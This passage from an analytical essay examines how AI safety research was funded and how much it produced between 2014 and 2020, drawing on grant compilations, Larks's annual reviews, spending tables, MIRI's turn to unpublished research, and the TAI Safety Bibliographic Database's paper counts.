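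Earlier technical funding was also divided between different approaches. Excluding OpenAI, the traceable technical awards from 2016 to 2019 total about $20 million. MIRI received about a third of this and CHAI more than a quarter, not counting BERI's spending on CHAI's behalf. CHAI's proposed topics in 2016 included learning human values from text and video, which could involve neural networks, and conceptual questions about ideal value systems, which need not. The $2.4 million for the Montreal institute, a centre of deep-learning research, is easier to connect with neural networks.

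OpenAI's $30 million is the hardest award to classify. It was general support, so it could pay for any of the laboratory's work, most of which aimed to make AI more capable. At the end of 2016 OpenAI had about one and a half full-time safety researchers, and 52 people worked there in its first year. Dividing the award in proportion to those numbers would give safety less than $0.9 million. OpenAI's safety work then expanded, so the real share was probably larger, but counting the whole $30 million as safety funding would overstate the funding for safety papers.

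### McAleese's compilation for 2014 to 2024

Stephen McAleese combined several of these records in an overview of AI safety funding, which he updated in January 2025 to include all the data for 2024. He covered research on risks from advanced AI and left out work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs. He took grants from the databases of Open Philanthropy and other major funds, selected those for AI safety and added them up by funder and year.

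Like Farquhar, McAleese had to avoid counting regranted money twice. In 2023, for instance, Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund $3.1 million, and the fund gave roughly $4.3 million to AI safety projects. He therefore subtracted grants to the fund from Open Philanthropy's total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also gave to the Long-Term Future Fund, but he described no similar correction for that money.

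He counted multi-year grants in full in the year of the award. He recognised that this made Open Philanthropy's total jump from year to year, and gave CHAI's 2021 renewal as an example. In his figures, the foundation's average AI safety grant was $1.67 million, more than six times the median, which shows how uneven the grants were. Total funding grew by about $13 million a year on average over the whole period, but it fluctuated between 2017 and 2020.

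His main chart omits company spending, most individual donations, smaller funds and ordinary academic grants. He separately estimated that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture were contributing about $32 million a year by 2023, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. That is about 70% of the $46 million he reported for Open Philanthropy in 2023. The estimate can't be applied to 2020, because Anthropic and Conjecture did not yet exist, but it shows that a chart of grants can omit a large amount of funding.

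Estimates of academic funding are even less certain. McAleese's model gave a range of $220,000 to $64 million for the yearly contribution from outside the usual safety donors, depending on how much loosely related research is counted. His cautious best guess was $1 million.

### Funding outside the grant records

Neural-network safety research drew on several funding sources that charts of grant data omit, especially company budgets. OpenAI received a large grant, but in March 2019 it also created a capped-profit company to raise much more from investors for staff and computing power. After that, investors could fund a growing share of its safety budget without any new entry in a grant database.

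University groups also had other supporters. When Open Philanthropy assessed CHAI in 2016, Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA (the US military's research agency), and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust (a British charity). He had also applied to the US National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million. A search of AI safety funders would find only the Future of Life Institute money. Some grants are not public, and the compiler of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, who used Coefficient Giving's public grants, did not know how much the foundation gave in non-public ones.

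Individual donations are also easy to miss, and many of the largest known ones went to MIRI. Blake Borgeson gave it $300,000 in 2016, and people who had made money from cryptocurrency gave generously in 2017. Leaving these gifts out mainly understates funding for agent foundations. Company budgets are probably a larger omission, and they mainly affect the figures for neural-network research, so grant totals are likely to make neural-network safety research look less well funded than it was.

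The PhD fellowships are an exception, because the records count their full cost as AI safety money whatever the fellows later published.

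## The annual reviews as a record of budgets and output

Grant databases record what funders promised, but not what organisations spent or what research they produced. Larks, who had a background in institutional investment, gathered this information by asking the organisations and reading their papers for the reviews published each December from 2016. Open Philanthropy had already examined MIRI but had not compared it with any alternative, and for the first three years Larks knew of nobody else attempting a comparison.

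### How Larks judged research against budgets

The procedure stayed much the same from year to year. Larks collected the year's papers, grouped them by organisation and wrote a short verdict on most of them. Larks also asked the organisations what they had spent, what they planned to spend the following year and how much they held in reserve, and sent many of them drafts to check. Larks then compared output with budget to estimate roughly what an average dollar had bought, and considered whether the next dollar was likely to achieve more or less.

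Safety research has no standard unit, so Larks could not literally divide an organization's output by its budget. GiveWell can estimate how many years of life a health charity adds, but Larks had to read the papers and judge how much one on decision theory was worth compared with one on policy. In 2017 Larks admitted to having again failed to reduce the choice of where to donate to a science. Larks published the final donation decisions in a simple letter-substitution cipher to encourage readers to reach their own conclusions first.

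Many papers had authors from several organisations. In 2016 Larks gave most of the credit for these to the first author's organisation. If an author had two affiliations, Larks preferred a group devoted to existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) over a university. MIRI got only partial credit for *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* because the lead author, Jan Leike, had been at the Australian National University. In later years Larks listed each paper under its first author's organisation and mentioned the others in a note. This avoids double counting, but the listed organisation's budget may not cover all the work on a paper. Two of CHAI's 2020 papers on learning rewards, for example, had co-authors at DeepMind, and CHAI's budget would not include their salaries.

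Larks also asked whether someone with no interest in AI risk would have written a given paper anyway. MIRI's work did very well on this test, because hardly anyone else would have worked on the same problems. Research on the safety of existing learning systems did worse, since companies have their own reasons to do it. Larks thought MIRI might be making a mistake when it announced in 2016 that it would do more work on machine learning.

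The replaceability test makes sense for a donor, but it biases the reviews as a record of the field. In 2017 Larks was reluctant to give much credit to papers that made current systems safer without addressing the larger problems, believing that such work probably brought dangerous AI closer. Larks said there were many such papers and deliberately did not name them. A good number were probably about neural networks.

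Larks mostly did not count blog posts, talks and conferences, because outsiders find papers easier to evaluate. This rule mattered most for MIRI. In 2017 MIRI listed several posts on its research forum as major achievements, including the solution to a problem about agents that model one another. Larks decided to wait until they came out as papers, and acknowledged that this choice greatly affected the assessment. With the posts included, MIRI's research might have been speeding up, but on papers alone 2017 looked weaker than 2016. Larks later relaxed the rule, and all three MIRI items in the 2020 review were forum posts or series of posts.

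Each review came out before the year ended, so Larks tried to cover the twelve months from the previous December. The 2020 review therefore covers papers from about December 2019 to November 2020, while most of its spending figures are for the calendar year and include an estimate for the last few weeks. The reviews also include some older papers, such as one on participatory budgeting that appears in the 2020 review, although part of it dated from 2016, because Larks had missed it the first time.

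### Changes in coverage

The 2016 review gave spending figures for three research organisations: MIRI, FHI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small group that studies several kinds of disaster. The 2020 review gave figures for eleven. The total spending reported in each review would therefore rise rapidly over the period even if no organisation had increased its spending.

Coverage of the companies changed even more. In 2016 OpenAI got a few sentences and DeepMind had no section, although Larks discussed some work by its researchers. By 2019 both had full sections. Larks read more widely for the 2018 review and added several other groups, then also assessed grantmakers such as the Long-Term Future Fund in 2019 and 2020. Larks did not evaluate Open Philanthropy or the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2019 because of conflicts of interest. Larks had also been a summer fellow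 at MIRI and disclosed friendships with staff at several of the organisations.

From 2019 Larks labelled papers by topic, but the labels do not identify research on neural networks. In 2019 Larks gave the label "ML_safety" (machine-learning safety) to a paper by Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher at MIRI, that proves a theorem about how a learner can avoid traps with occasional human help. The theorem does not depend on neural networks. In 2020 Larks dropped the label and added others, including "ValueLearning", "Transparency" and "GPT-3".

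Larks also changed the formula for runway, the number of years an organisation could keep going on its cash and pledges. In 2018 Larks divided reserves by the next year's budget minus committed annual funding, but from 2019 divided them by the whole budget. Suppose a centre has $3 million in hand and plans to spend $2 million next year, of which a funder has already committed $0.5 million. Its runway is 3 / (2 − 0.5) = 2 years under the 2018 formula and 3 / 2 = 1.5 years under the later one. The change in formula alone would make its reported runway fall by a quarter.

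### Reported spending, 2015 to 2020

The table combines the figures from the reviews, using the most recent one for each year. It includes Ought, a San Francisco organisation that studied ways to break hard questions into parts that are easier to check. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), in London, was called the Foundational Research Institute until 2020 and prioritises preventing suffering. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is part of the University of Cambridge.

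| Organisation | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1.65m | $1.75m | $1.9m | $3.75m | $6.05m | $7.5m |
| CHAI | – | – | – | $1.45m | $2.0m | $1.65m |
| BERI | – | – | – | – | $3.5m | $3.12m |
| Ought | – | – | – | $0.5m | $1.2m | $1.2m |
| CLR | – | – | – | $0.84m | $1.4m | $1.1m |
| GCRI | $0.10m | $0.17m | $0.12m | $0.14m | $0.25m | $0.30m |
| AI Impacts | – | – | $0.06m | – | $0.32m | $0.30m |
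| FHI | – | $1.38m | – | – | – | – |
| CSER | – | – | £0.75m | £0.79m | £0.80m | £0.85m |

A few entries are not quite comparable with the rest. CLR's 2018 figure covers its parent organisation, the Effective Altruism Foundation. The 2017 figures for AI Impacts and CSER are approximate annual budgets. CSER's later figures are for financial years ending in the year shown. FHI reported £1.1 million, which Larks converted to dollars.

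Larks also reported each organisation's whole budget, whereas Farquhar counted only the share spent on AI safety. CSER spent a little less than half of its money on AI in 2017, by Larks's estimate, and GCRI also works on nuclear war and asteroids. The table therefore overstates these groups' spending on AI safety, and their budgets may change for reasons unrelated to AI.

Among the larger organisations, only MIRI has a long series of figures. Its figures for 2015 and 2016 match Farquhar's. Its spending then more than quadrupled in four years, with most of the increase after 2017. It nearly doubled in 2018 and rose by another 61% in 2019.

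After receiving a large award, CHAI increased its spending more slowly than its founder and main funder had hoped in 2016. It spent $1.45 million in 2018 and did not reach $2 million a year until 2019.

Spending in 2018 and 2019 can be compared for MIRI, CHAI, Ought, CLR and GCRI. Their combined spending rose 63%, from $6.7 million to $10.9 million. Excluding MIRI, it rose 66%. Including BERI and AI Impacts in the 2019 total but not the 2018 total would have made the growth appear to be 120%.

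The comparison between 2019 and 2020 can include seven organisations that reported in dollars for both years. AI Safety Camp, which brings newcomers together to try research, and Convergence, a small strategy group, also reported in dollars for both years, but together they spent only $24,000 in 2020.

| Group | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | $14.72m | $15.17m | +3% |
| Without MIRI | $8.67m | $7.67m | −11% |
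| Without BERI | $11.22m | $12.05m | +7% |
| Without MIRI or BERI | $5.17m | $4.55m | −12% |

The small overall rise came from MIRI, whose spending increased by $1.45 million while the other six organisations' combined spending fell by $1 million. Some of MIRI's extra money paid for places outside Berkeley where researchers could live and keep working together in person during the pandemic, rather than for a larger research programme.

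BERI gave out $1.6 million in grants in the year to November 2019, including $600,000 to MIRI. If BERI's $3.5 million includes those grants, the 2019 total counts MIRI's $600,000 twice. BERI also employed engineers to work alongside CHAI's researchers, so CHAI's papers drew on resources outside its own budget. Excluding BERI raises overall growth to 7% but hardly changes the fall among the remaining organisations.

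The 3% rise is also too small to trust, because organisations later corrected their figures. In December 2019 Ought estimated its spending for that year at $1 million, and a year later the figure was $1.2 million. CLR's rose from $1.125 million to $1.4 million, partly because of exchange rates, travel and its move to Britain. Across the six organisations in both reviews, corrections raised the 2019 total by $0.52 million, more than the $0.46 million increase from 2019 to 2020 for the group of seven. If the 2020 figures needed similar corrections, growth would have been closer to 6% or 7%.

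### Plans and outcomes

The reviews also show how well organisations predicted their own spending. Six of the seven had given Larks a spending plan for 2020 a year earlier.

| Organisation | Planned for 2020 | Spent in 2020 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $6.80m | $7.50m | +10% |
| CHAI | $2.15m | $1.65m | −23% |
| Ought | $2.50m | $1.20m | −52% |
| CLR | $1.00m | $1.10m | +11% |
| AI Impacts | $0.33m | $0.30m | −8% |
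| GCRI | $0.25m | $0.30m | +20% |
| Total | $13.02m | $12.05m | −7% |

Ought had the largest shortfall in spending. It hired more slowly than planned and stopped running experiments with human participants. CHAI blamed the pandemic for its shortfall. Two British university groups also underspent. CSER spent £854,000 of a planned £1.1 million, and the Global Priorities Institute, a philosophy and economics centre at Oxford, spent £850,000 of a planned £1.4 million.

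Budgets also differed from spending in 2019, before the pandemic. CHAI budgeted about $3 million for that year and spent $2 million. MIRI spent more than it had planned. In late 2017 it aimed to spend $3.5 million in 2019, by late 2018 it had raised this to about $4.8 million, and it spent $6.05 million. Planned budgets are therefore a poor substitute for spending figures, especially at a university centre that is trying to grow. Farquhar's forecast for 2017 depended heavily on such centres.

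A lack of money does not explain most of the shortfall in 2020. Between the two reviews, the cash and pledges of the six organisations in the table rose from $17.8 million to $22.1 million. MIRI accounts for nearly all of that increase, but the other five as a group, which spent 27% less than planned, also had slightly more than before. Ought's reserves grew from $1.8 million to $3.1 million. That growth and a much smaller planned budget extended its runway from 0.7 to 2.2 years.

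AI Impacts was in a weaker financial position, with $190,000 in hand and plans to cut its spending to $200,000 in 2021. In a comment on the 2020 review, an employee of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also disputed that the field had enough money, and said FLI was short of funds for policy research. By 2020, however, hiring seems to have limited the larger technical groups more than money did.

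The seven organisations together expected to spend $15 million in 2021, slightly less than in 2020. CHAI and CLR planned to expand again, while MIRI and BERI planned to spend less.

### Research without a budget

Some of the most productive groups did not supply budgets, so their output cannot be compared with their spending. FHI gave a budget figure in 2016, asked Larks to leave it out in 2017 and did not reply to questions in the next two years. After the 2020 review came out, it told Larks that it could not share the financial information but would welcome donations. The missing budget is a serious gap because Larks had found FHI's list of publications impressive in 2017 and reviewed more than twenty of its papers in 2020.

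The lack of budgets for the companies' safety teams is a larger problem for anyone interested in neural networks. Larks gave no safety budget for DeepMind or OpenAI and, unlike Farquhar, did not try to estimate one. Larks had little need for the figure because small donors could hardly affect these teams.

Some of the neural-network safety work that Larks admired most had no matching entry for spending in the reviews. Larks thought *Concrete Problems* was arguably the best paper of 2016, but it came from researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and not from any of the organisations under review. Larks's favourite paper of 2017 was possibly the one by Christiano and colleagues on learning from human preferences, a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. By 2020 Larks thought that more and more of the best work was coming from places where an extra donation would make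 little difference, such as FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI.

CHAI has a budget figure but an incomplete list of papers. As a university centre, it published far more than Larks could read, and Larks warned that the reviews understated its output more than anyone else's. They would cover all the work of a small group with one report, but only a selection of CHAI's. Dividing CHAI's $1.65 million by the number of its papers in the 2020 review would overstate the cost per paper. Using a full publication list would understate the cost of a safety paper, because not all of CHAI's research was about the dangers of advanced AI.

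### MIRI's unpublished research

The reviews had MIRI's spending for every year, but after MIRI decided in November 2018 to keep most results private by default, they could show only a small part of its research. Larks had known that MIRI was planning some secret work, but had expected it to be in addition to the existing programmes. Instead, nearly everything became private, and Larks wrote in the 2018 review that, with a few exceptions, MIRI had published essentially nothing that year.

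In 2016 Larks discussed eight papers as MIRI's work, against a budget of $1.75 million, or about $219,000 per paper. In 2020 Larks discussed three items, all of them forum posts or series of posts, against a budget of $7.5 million, or $2.5 million per item. The budget per item rose about elevenfold, but nobody outside MIRI could tell how much of that increase reflected lower productivity and how much came from work that MIRI kept private.

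Larks saw good arguments for secrecy. Some safety research might also help people build dangerous systems, and if funding depended on publication, researchers might release work they should have kept private or avoid risky topics. But an organisation might also publish nothing because it had found nothing, or because its staff enjoyed believing that they had important secrets. A donor who simply trusts a secretive organisation cannot tell these cases apart.

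One solution Larks considered was for large donors to read the private work and vouch for it to smaller ones, but Larks knew of no such arrangement at MIRI. Another was to rely on researchers so strictly honest that outsiders could take their word, but Larks did not think that MIRI, or many other organisations, met this standard. After years of donating to MIRI, Larks stopped in 2019 because of the lack of disclosure and MIRI's already large budget. In 2020 Larks still thought well of the little that MIRI released, but would not recommend funding a large organisation for many years without tangible evidence.

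In its update for 2019, MIRI said that its undisclosed research had progressed more slowly than expected. Larks gave this little weight, arguing that such assessments mostly reflect how optimistic or sales-minded an organisation is. In December 2020, just after that year's review came out, MIRI announced that the main line of research it had pursued since 2017 was not making much progress and that it would change direction. Some staff were leaving as a result. The earlier admission had been a useful warning, and at least part of the drop in visible output seems to have reflected real difficulties with the research.

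In a comparison of money and papers, MIRI's period of private research is best treated as missing data. Recording it as zero output would make the field look less productive just when MIRI, its largest specialised non-profit, was spending the most. Assuming that MIRI kept producing papers at its old rate would be equally unjustified, given what it said about its progress.

### Counting papers on neural networks

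The bibliographies of the 2016 and 2020 reviews are complete enough for a rough count. The count uses the earlier definition of a neural-network safety paper and also requires papers without experiments to analyse trained networks at length. It excludes papers written mainly to make AI more capable, such as the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, although Larks reviewed it.

| | 2016 | 2020 |
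|---|---|---|
| Entries in the bibliography | 67 | 108 |
| Clear neural-network safety papers | 1 | 6 |
| With borderline cases | 3 | 13 |

*Concrete Problems* is the one clear case in 2016, though two others might qualify. MIRI's *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* is a research agenda about learning systems in general, and a paper by Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang estimates how often a trained model will make mistakes on unfamiliar data.

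In 2020 the six clear cases came from several places:

- At OpenAI, Stiennon and colleagues used human feedback to train a language model to write summaries.
- Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind looked for ways to stop agents from gaining by tampering with their feedback.
- Two papers came from CHAI. Reddy and colleagues taught agents what people want by asking about hypothetical behaviour, and Gleave and colleagues measured how far apart two reward functions are.
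- Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether language models could predict common moral judgements.
- A team at AI Safety Camp studied whether rewards learned in some versions of a video game carry over to others.

Seven more 2020 entries are borderline. Three are essays that analyse trained systems or proposals for training them, including Evan Hubinger's comparison of eleven approaches to building safe advanced AI. Three report experiments in simple environments, and how much their results have to do with neural networks is debatable. The last is about preventing chatbots from saying offensive things, which clearly involves neural networks but may have little to do with advanced AI.

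The 2020 bibliography contains more of this research than the 2016 one, both in number and as a share of entries. Clear cases rose from 1.5% of entries to 5.6%, or from 4.5% to 12% with borderline cases included. Some of the increase must come from Larks's wider coverage. In 2016, DeepMind had no section, OpenAI's was only a few sentences long, and AI Safety Camp did not exist. The 2016 figures might have been higher if Larks had covered the companies as thoroughly as in 2020.

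The two bibliographies also differ in what they include. The 2016 bibliography has older background reading, such as a 2008 paper on the drives that AI systems might develop, and many papers by grantees of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) on subjects like privacy and sampling methods. Both lower the share of neural-network papers. In 2020 Larks listed only works that had their own paragraph, leaving out papers mentioned in passing. Both years' totals also include work on philosophy, policy and forecasting, so neither percentage is a share of technical research alone.

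The 2017 bibliography is even harder to use. Larks had looked through papers that followed up *Concrete Problems*, and the list includes several machine-learning papers that the review never discusses. One is about using neural networks to pick out cells in microscope images. Counting every neural-network paper on the list would produce a sharp jump in 2017 that reflected Larks's search method more than any change in safety research.

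In 2020, MIRI accounted for 49% of the spending by the seven organisations but produced none of the year's six clear neural-network papers. CHAI led two of them and was the only one of the seven to lead any. Two more came from companies without a published safety budget, and another from a camp that spent $11,162 that year. The last had a first author outside the organisations under review. Most of the money in the reviews therefore went to groups that did other kinds of work, and groups with unknown or very small spending produced most of the neural-network papers.

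This makes total reported spending a poor predictor of neural-network research. The total could double because MIRI grew, with no new neural-network papers, and it would not change if DeepMind doubled its safety team. CHAI is the best candidate for comparing spending with output directly, since it reported its budget and regularly published neural-network papers, but the comparison would require a full list of its publications.

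### After the 2020 review

Larks published a final review in December 2021. The closest successor for research is the "Shallow Review" of AI safety by Gavin Leech and co-authors, published in November 2023, December 2024 and December 2025. It sorts work by research agenda instead of by organisation. For donors, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz published long guides to non-profits in 2024 and 2025. Neither project records the yearly spending, planned spending and reserves of a fixed set of organisations, so they cannot be used to extend Larks's spending figures.

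## The 2020 bibliography of safety papers

Larks chose papers with donors in mind, so the annual reviews can't show how many safety papers there were. Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, published on 22 December 2020, came much closer to a full list. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

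Riedel and Deibel wanted to help donors judge organisations by their research, and to give later projects, such as a regularly updated review of the field, a bibliography to build on. Riedel described the database as a personal side project and said that neither had technical expertise in AI safety.

### What the database covers

About 930 works met the compilers' criteria for inclusion. The compilers aimed for full coverage only of formal works dated 2016 to 2020 from 17 organisations that focused at least partly on safety, which make up about 360 of the total. Formal works include journal articles, conference papers, preprints, white papers, theses and books. The 17 organisations include MIRI, CHAI, DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as policy groups such as CSET.

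The other 570 or so works include older research, papers by people outside the 17 organisations, and web content. Coverage of these categories is patchy. Riedel and Deibel counted 358 web items, including 106 posts from the AI Alignment Forum, 38 from LessWrong and 17 from the Effective Altruism Forum. They called their selection of web items "pretty random".

The bibliography's compilers found papers mainly by asking the organisations, almost all of which replied, and by going through existing reviews and reading lists. They also tried following citations and checking researchers' personal web pages, but this found too few new papers for the time it took. Their sources included Larks's reviews, and Larks thanked them for lists of papers that the 2020 review would otherwise have missed. Agreement between the two bibliographies is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

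Riedel and Deibel linked a paper to an organisation if an author gave it as an affiliation or if the paper acknowledged its funding. When a paper was linked to several of the 17 organisations, they divided the credit equally, which is simple but doesn't reflect who did most of the work. A paper with a first author at CHAI and two co-authors at DeepMind would count as half a paper for each, whereas Larks would list it under CHAI.

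The rule also fits some organisations badly. BERI does not require researchers to acknowledge its help, so its total omits much of the work it supported. AI Impacts publishes mostly on its own website, and the compilers included only its featured articles.

### The test of motive

The compilers left out a paper if its authors would probably have written it even without any concern about transformative AI. Larks used much the same test to decide how much credit a paper deserved, rather than whether to include it.

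Papers had to be written for other researchers and contain some substance on safety, but they did not need peer review. Relevance to safety was not enough, because the database would then have had to include every paper on adversarial examples. Papers did not have to mention transformative AI, since some researchers work in places where the subject would seem too strange.

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, objected that the test favoured well-known safety organisations. The database included AugMix, a method by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues for making image classifiers more robust, but left out a paper on common image corruptions that had the same first author and publication year and four times as many citations. Steinhardt wrote that the main difference was AugMix's co-authors at DeepMind. He also asked why the database included his own work on verification (proving that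 a network meets a specification) but not similar papers by Eric Wong and Jeremy Cohen.

Riedel added the missing papers but expected to remove them at the next review as too focused on near-term problems. Steinhardt replied that about half of the DeepMind papers would then have to be removed too, since they were on almost identical topics. Riedel agreed that most of them should be. The published version therefore counted more DeepMind papers than a consistent use of the test would have allowed.

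They also disagreed about what motive meant. Riedel explained that it referred to whether a topic was unusually likely to lead to results on the safety of transformative AI, not to the authors' intentions. But a robustness paper could pass that test and still fail the written rule, because companies might have paid for it anyway. Steinhardt suggested including early papers that started an important line of work, such as the first ones on adversarial examples. Riedel liked the idea but could not tell which papers were important without expert help.

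An experiment gives some idea of how hard the labels are to reproduce. In *RAFT*, Alex, Lifland and colleagues (2021), including Riedel, turned 1,689 of the database's records, including rejected ones, into a test for language models. They also gave paid crowd workers the inclusion rules and 50 labelled examples, and took the majority answer of five workers on each of 100 further records.

Alex and colleagues scored the answers with F1, averaged over the two labels. F1 reaches 1 only if a labeller finds every work with a given label and applies the label to no others. The crowd workers scored 0.609 and GPT-3 scored 0.656, while always choosing the more common label would have scored 0.344. Experts would probably have done better, since Alex and colleagues counted this among the tasks that need specialist knowledge. The written rules alone were not enough for other people to reproduce the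 labels.

### Citation rankings

The database also ranks works by Google Scholar citations. Over the five years, FHI had by far the most citations for meta safety (forecasting, governance and strategy). For technical safety, who ranks first can depend on which borderline papers are included. According to Steinhardt, the missing paper on image corruptions would have topped the 2019 list by a wide margin.

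Riedel and Deibel gave a similar warning. Papers on self-driving cars or on interpreting neural networks have large audiences outside AI safety, so a few of them can dominate a ranking. Older papers also have an advantage because they have had more time to be cited. The compilers recorded only running totals, so the data do not show when interest in a paper grew.

### Growth before 2020

The compilers' chart covers every year from 2016 to 2020, but their text gives figures only for the last two. The 17 organisations produced 73 formal technical papers in 2019 and 50 in 2020. That leaves about 237 of the roughly 360 works, which must be technical papers from 2016 to 2018 and meta safety papers from all five years.

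These figures are enough to show that technical output had grown by 2019. If the organisations had already been producing 73 technical papers a year, 219 of the 237 papers would be technical papers from 2016 to 2018, leaving only 18 meta safety papers for the whole period. That is far too few, because several of the organisations worked mainly on policy and strategy.

The size of the increase depends on the share of meta safety papers. If they made up a third of the 360, there were about 39 technical papers a year from 2016 to 2018, and if they made up half, about 19. Technical output in 2019 was therefore roughly two to four times the average for those years.

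### The fall from 2019 to 2020

The drop in 2020 surprised the compilers, who had no convincing explanation for it. It affected the largest producers of technical papers, CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI, while the number of meta safety papers did not fall. The drop made the compilers doubt the data enough that they decided not to publish trends for individual organisations.

| Technical safety work counted | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
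|---|---|---|---|
| Formal papers, the 17 organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Formal papers, everyone | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| Formal papers, outside the 17 (by subtraction) | 19 | 32 | +68% |
| Formal papers and web content | 125 | 161 | +29% |

Technical safety research therefore shrank by a third, shrank slightly or grew by more than a quarter, depending on what the count includes. Spending by the organisations in Larks's reviews was roughly flat, but someone who used only the first row might conclude that funding no longer led to papers.

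The pandemic is the most obvious explanation for the decline, but it probably does not explain all of it. Most of the decline came from conference papers, and the pandemic disrupted both research and conferences. However, the number of meta safety papers at conferences rose, and the submission deadlines for two of the year's main machine-learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, passed before the lockdowns began. The pandemic could still have reduced the number of papers finished later in the year.

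Another possibility is that the compilers had not yet found many of the 2020 papers. Researchers can take months to report a paper to their organisation, and a review article can't list papers that came out after it. This would explain the whole fall only if the compilers had missed 23 papers from the 17 organisations, nearly a third of a true total of 73. For all formal papers the gap is only 10, so missing one paper in nine would be enough.

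Riedel and Deibel pointed out that late discovery does not explain why only technical papers declined in number. This objection is not decisive, because policy groups often publish reports on their own websites, where they may be easier to find than a new preprint by a university researcher. The rise in papers from outside the 17 organisations is harder to reconcile with late discovery. The compilers had no organisation to ask about most of these papers, so late discovery should have affected them at least as much.

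A later study supports the explanation that some recent papers had not yet been found when the bibliography was compiled. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) extended a collection of preprints from 2020, probably this one, and at first also found a sharp drop after 2019. Its forum summary, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, calls the drop spurious and says that the published dataset corrects it. The number of preprints rose once a classifier had added recent papers that the collection had missed. The classifier may have accepted papers that Riedel and Deibel would have rejected, so the result does not prove that output at the 17 organisations held steady.

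Researchers may also have moved from papers to blog posts. Formal papers fell by 10, and if the last row of the table adds web content to the formal papers from everyone, web items rose by 46, from 33 to 79. Total output then grew if an average post was worth more than about a fifth of a paper (10/46 ≈ 0.22). Many posts are probably worth less than that, but some report substantial research. The increase may also reflect which posts the compilers happened to see, because they chose web items haphazardly.

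Lastly, the compilers suggested that research had moved away from the listed organisations. Papers from elsewhere rose from 19 to 32, which makes up for more than half of the 23 lost. Some growth would be expected, since Open Philanthropy's fellowships paid PhD students at many universities. However, the compilers found outside papers mostly through reviews and reading lists, so these figures are less reliable than those for the organisations.

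Late discovery of papers and a shift to other authors and formats probably account for much of the decline, though the data can't show how much each contributed. MIRI's secrecy does not explain the decline, because MIRI had already stopped publishing most of its research in late 2018.

### Preprints that change year

The compilers date a preprint by when it first appeared and a published article by when it was published, so a preprint moves to a later year when a journal or conference publishes it. Their example is "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper by Ben Levinstein and MIRI's Nate Soares. It was available by 2017 but was formally published in 2020, so the database counts it as a 2020 paper. Anyone comparing papers with funding by year would match it to a budget at least three years too late.

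Moving a preprint to the year of its journal publication can make steady output look like growth. Suppose researchers post 60 preprints every year, and journals publish 20 of them the following year. A list compiled at the end of 2020 would show 80 papers for 2020, made up of that year's 60 preprints and 20 from 2019. It would show 60 for 2019, because the 20 papers moved to 2020 would be offset by 20 from 2018. Output would appear to have risen by a third. A year later, the figure for 2020 would fall to 60 as 20 of its preprints moved to 2021.

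The rule therefore raises the latest year's count, so it can't have caused the fall in 2020. If anything, new work fell more than the table shows. For instance, all of MIRI's formal papers for 2020 had first appeared as preprints several years earlier.

A small sample suggests that such moves are fairly common. *TAI Safety Research*, the public part of the RAFT data, contains 50 randomly chosen records from the database. Seven of its formal safety works from 2016 to 2020 have links to a preprint. One of these, a DeepMind paper on avoiding side effects, first appeared in June 2018 but is dated 2019.

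The compilers also did not always follow their own rule. A rejected paper on learning from images is dated 2020 and still listed as a manuscript, although it first appeared in October 2019. Dating every paper by its first appearance would solve both problems, but someone would have to look up the original date of every published article by hand.

### Finding the neural-network papers

The database has no category for neural networks. Its technical works include agent foundations and decision theory as well as robustness and verification. A rise in technical papers could therefore come from mathematicians, people training networks, or both. The compilers hoped to add finer categories later, but their examples, such as governance and transparency, would not have separated neural-network research from the rest.

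The motive test also excludes most work on robustness and interpretability, two of the main kinds of research on trained networks. The test suits a study of what safety donors added, but it probably undercounts neural-network safety papers, especially those from AI companies.

The 50 sample records show roughly what recoding would involve. The compilers accepted 28 of them as safety research, and 13 of those are formal works from 2016 to 2020. The records do not mark which of the 13 are technical, but their titles and abstracts suggest that seven are meta safety and six technical. The table applies the definition of a neural-network safety paper to those six.

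| Subject of the technical paper | Year listed | Concerns trained neural networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping agents from seizing control of their reward signal | 2016 | No |
| Backup goals in case an AI's main goals fail | 2016 | No |
| Letting a human adviser override a learning agent | 2018 | Probably |
| Penalising side effects in grid worlds | 2019 | Unclear |
| Predicting human choices with machine learning | 2019 | Unclear |
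| Learning rewards from people's preferences in Atari games | 2020 | Yes |

Only one of the six papers clearly qualifies, and three more might. For example, it is unclear from the abstract on side effects whether the agents stored what they learned in a table or in a network.

If the same shares applied to the 92 technical papers of 2019, between 15 and 61 of them would concern neural networks. That range is too narrow, because it leaves out the sampling error from drawing only six papers. Six papers are also far too few to establish a trend, though both clear negatives date from 2016 and the one clear positive from 2020, which would fit a shift towards neural networks.

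About ten of the 22 rejected records concern neural networks, and most of those are only about making systems more capable. Two have a stronger case for inclusion. "Thread: Circuits", from 2020, introduces a project by Chris Olah and colleagues to work out how a single network functions by examining its parts. Olah co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, and the project became a foundation of later safety work on interpretability. The other, also from 2020, presents a way to teach robots about human preferences that their existing model leaves out. Including both would raise the number of clear cases from one to three.

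The compilers accepted some works that seem further from AI safety, including one from 2005 that estimates how often cosmic catastrophes destroy planets. Anyone recoding the works therefore can't rely on the existing labels.

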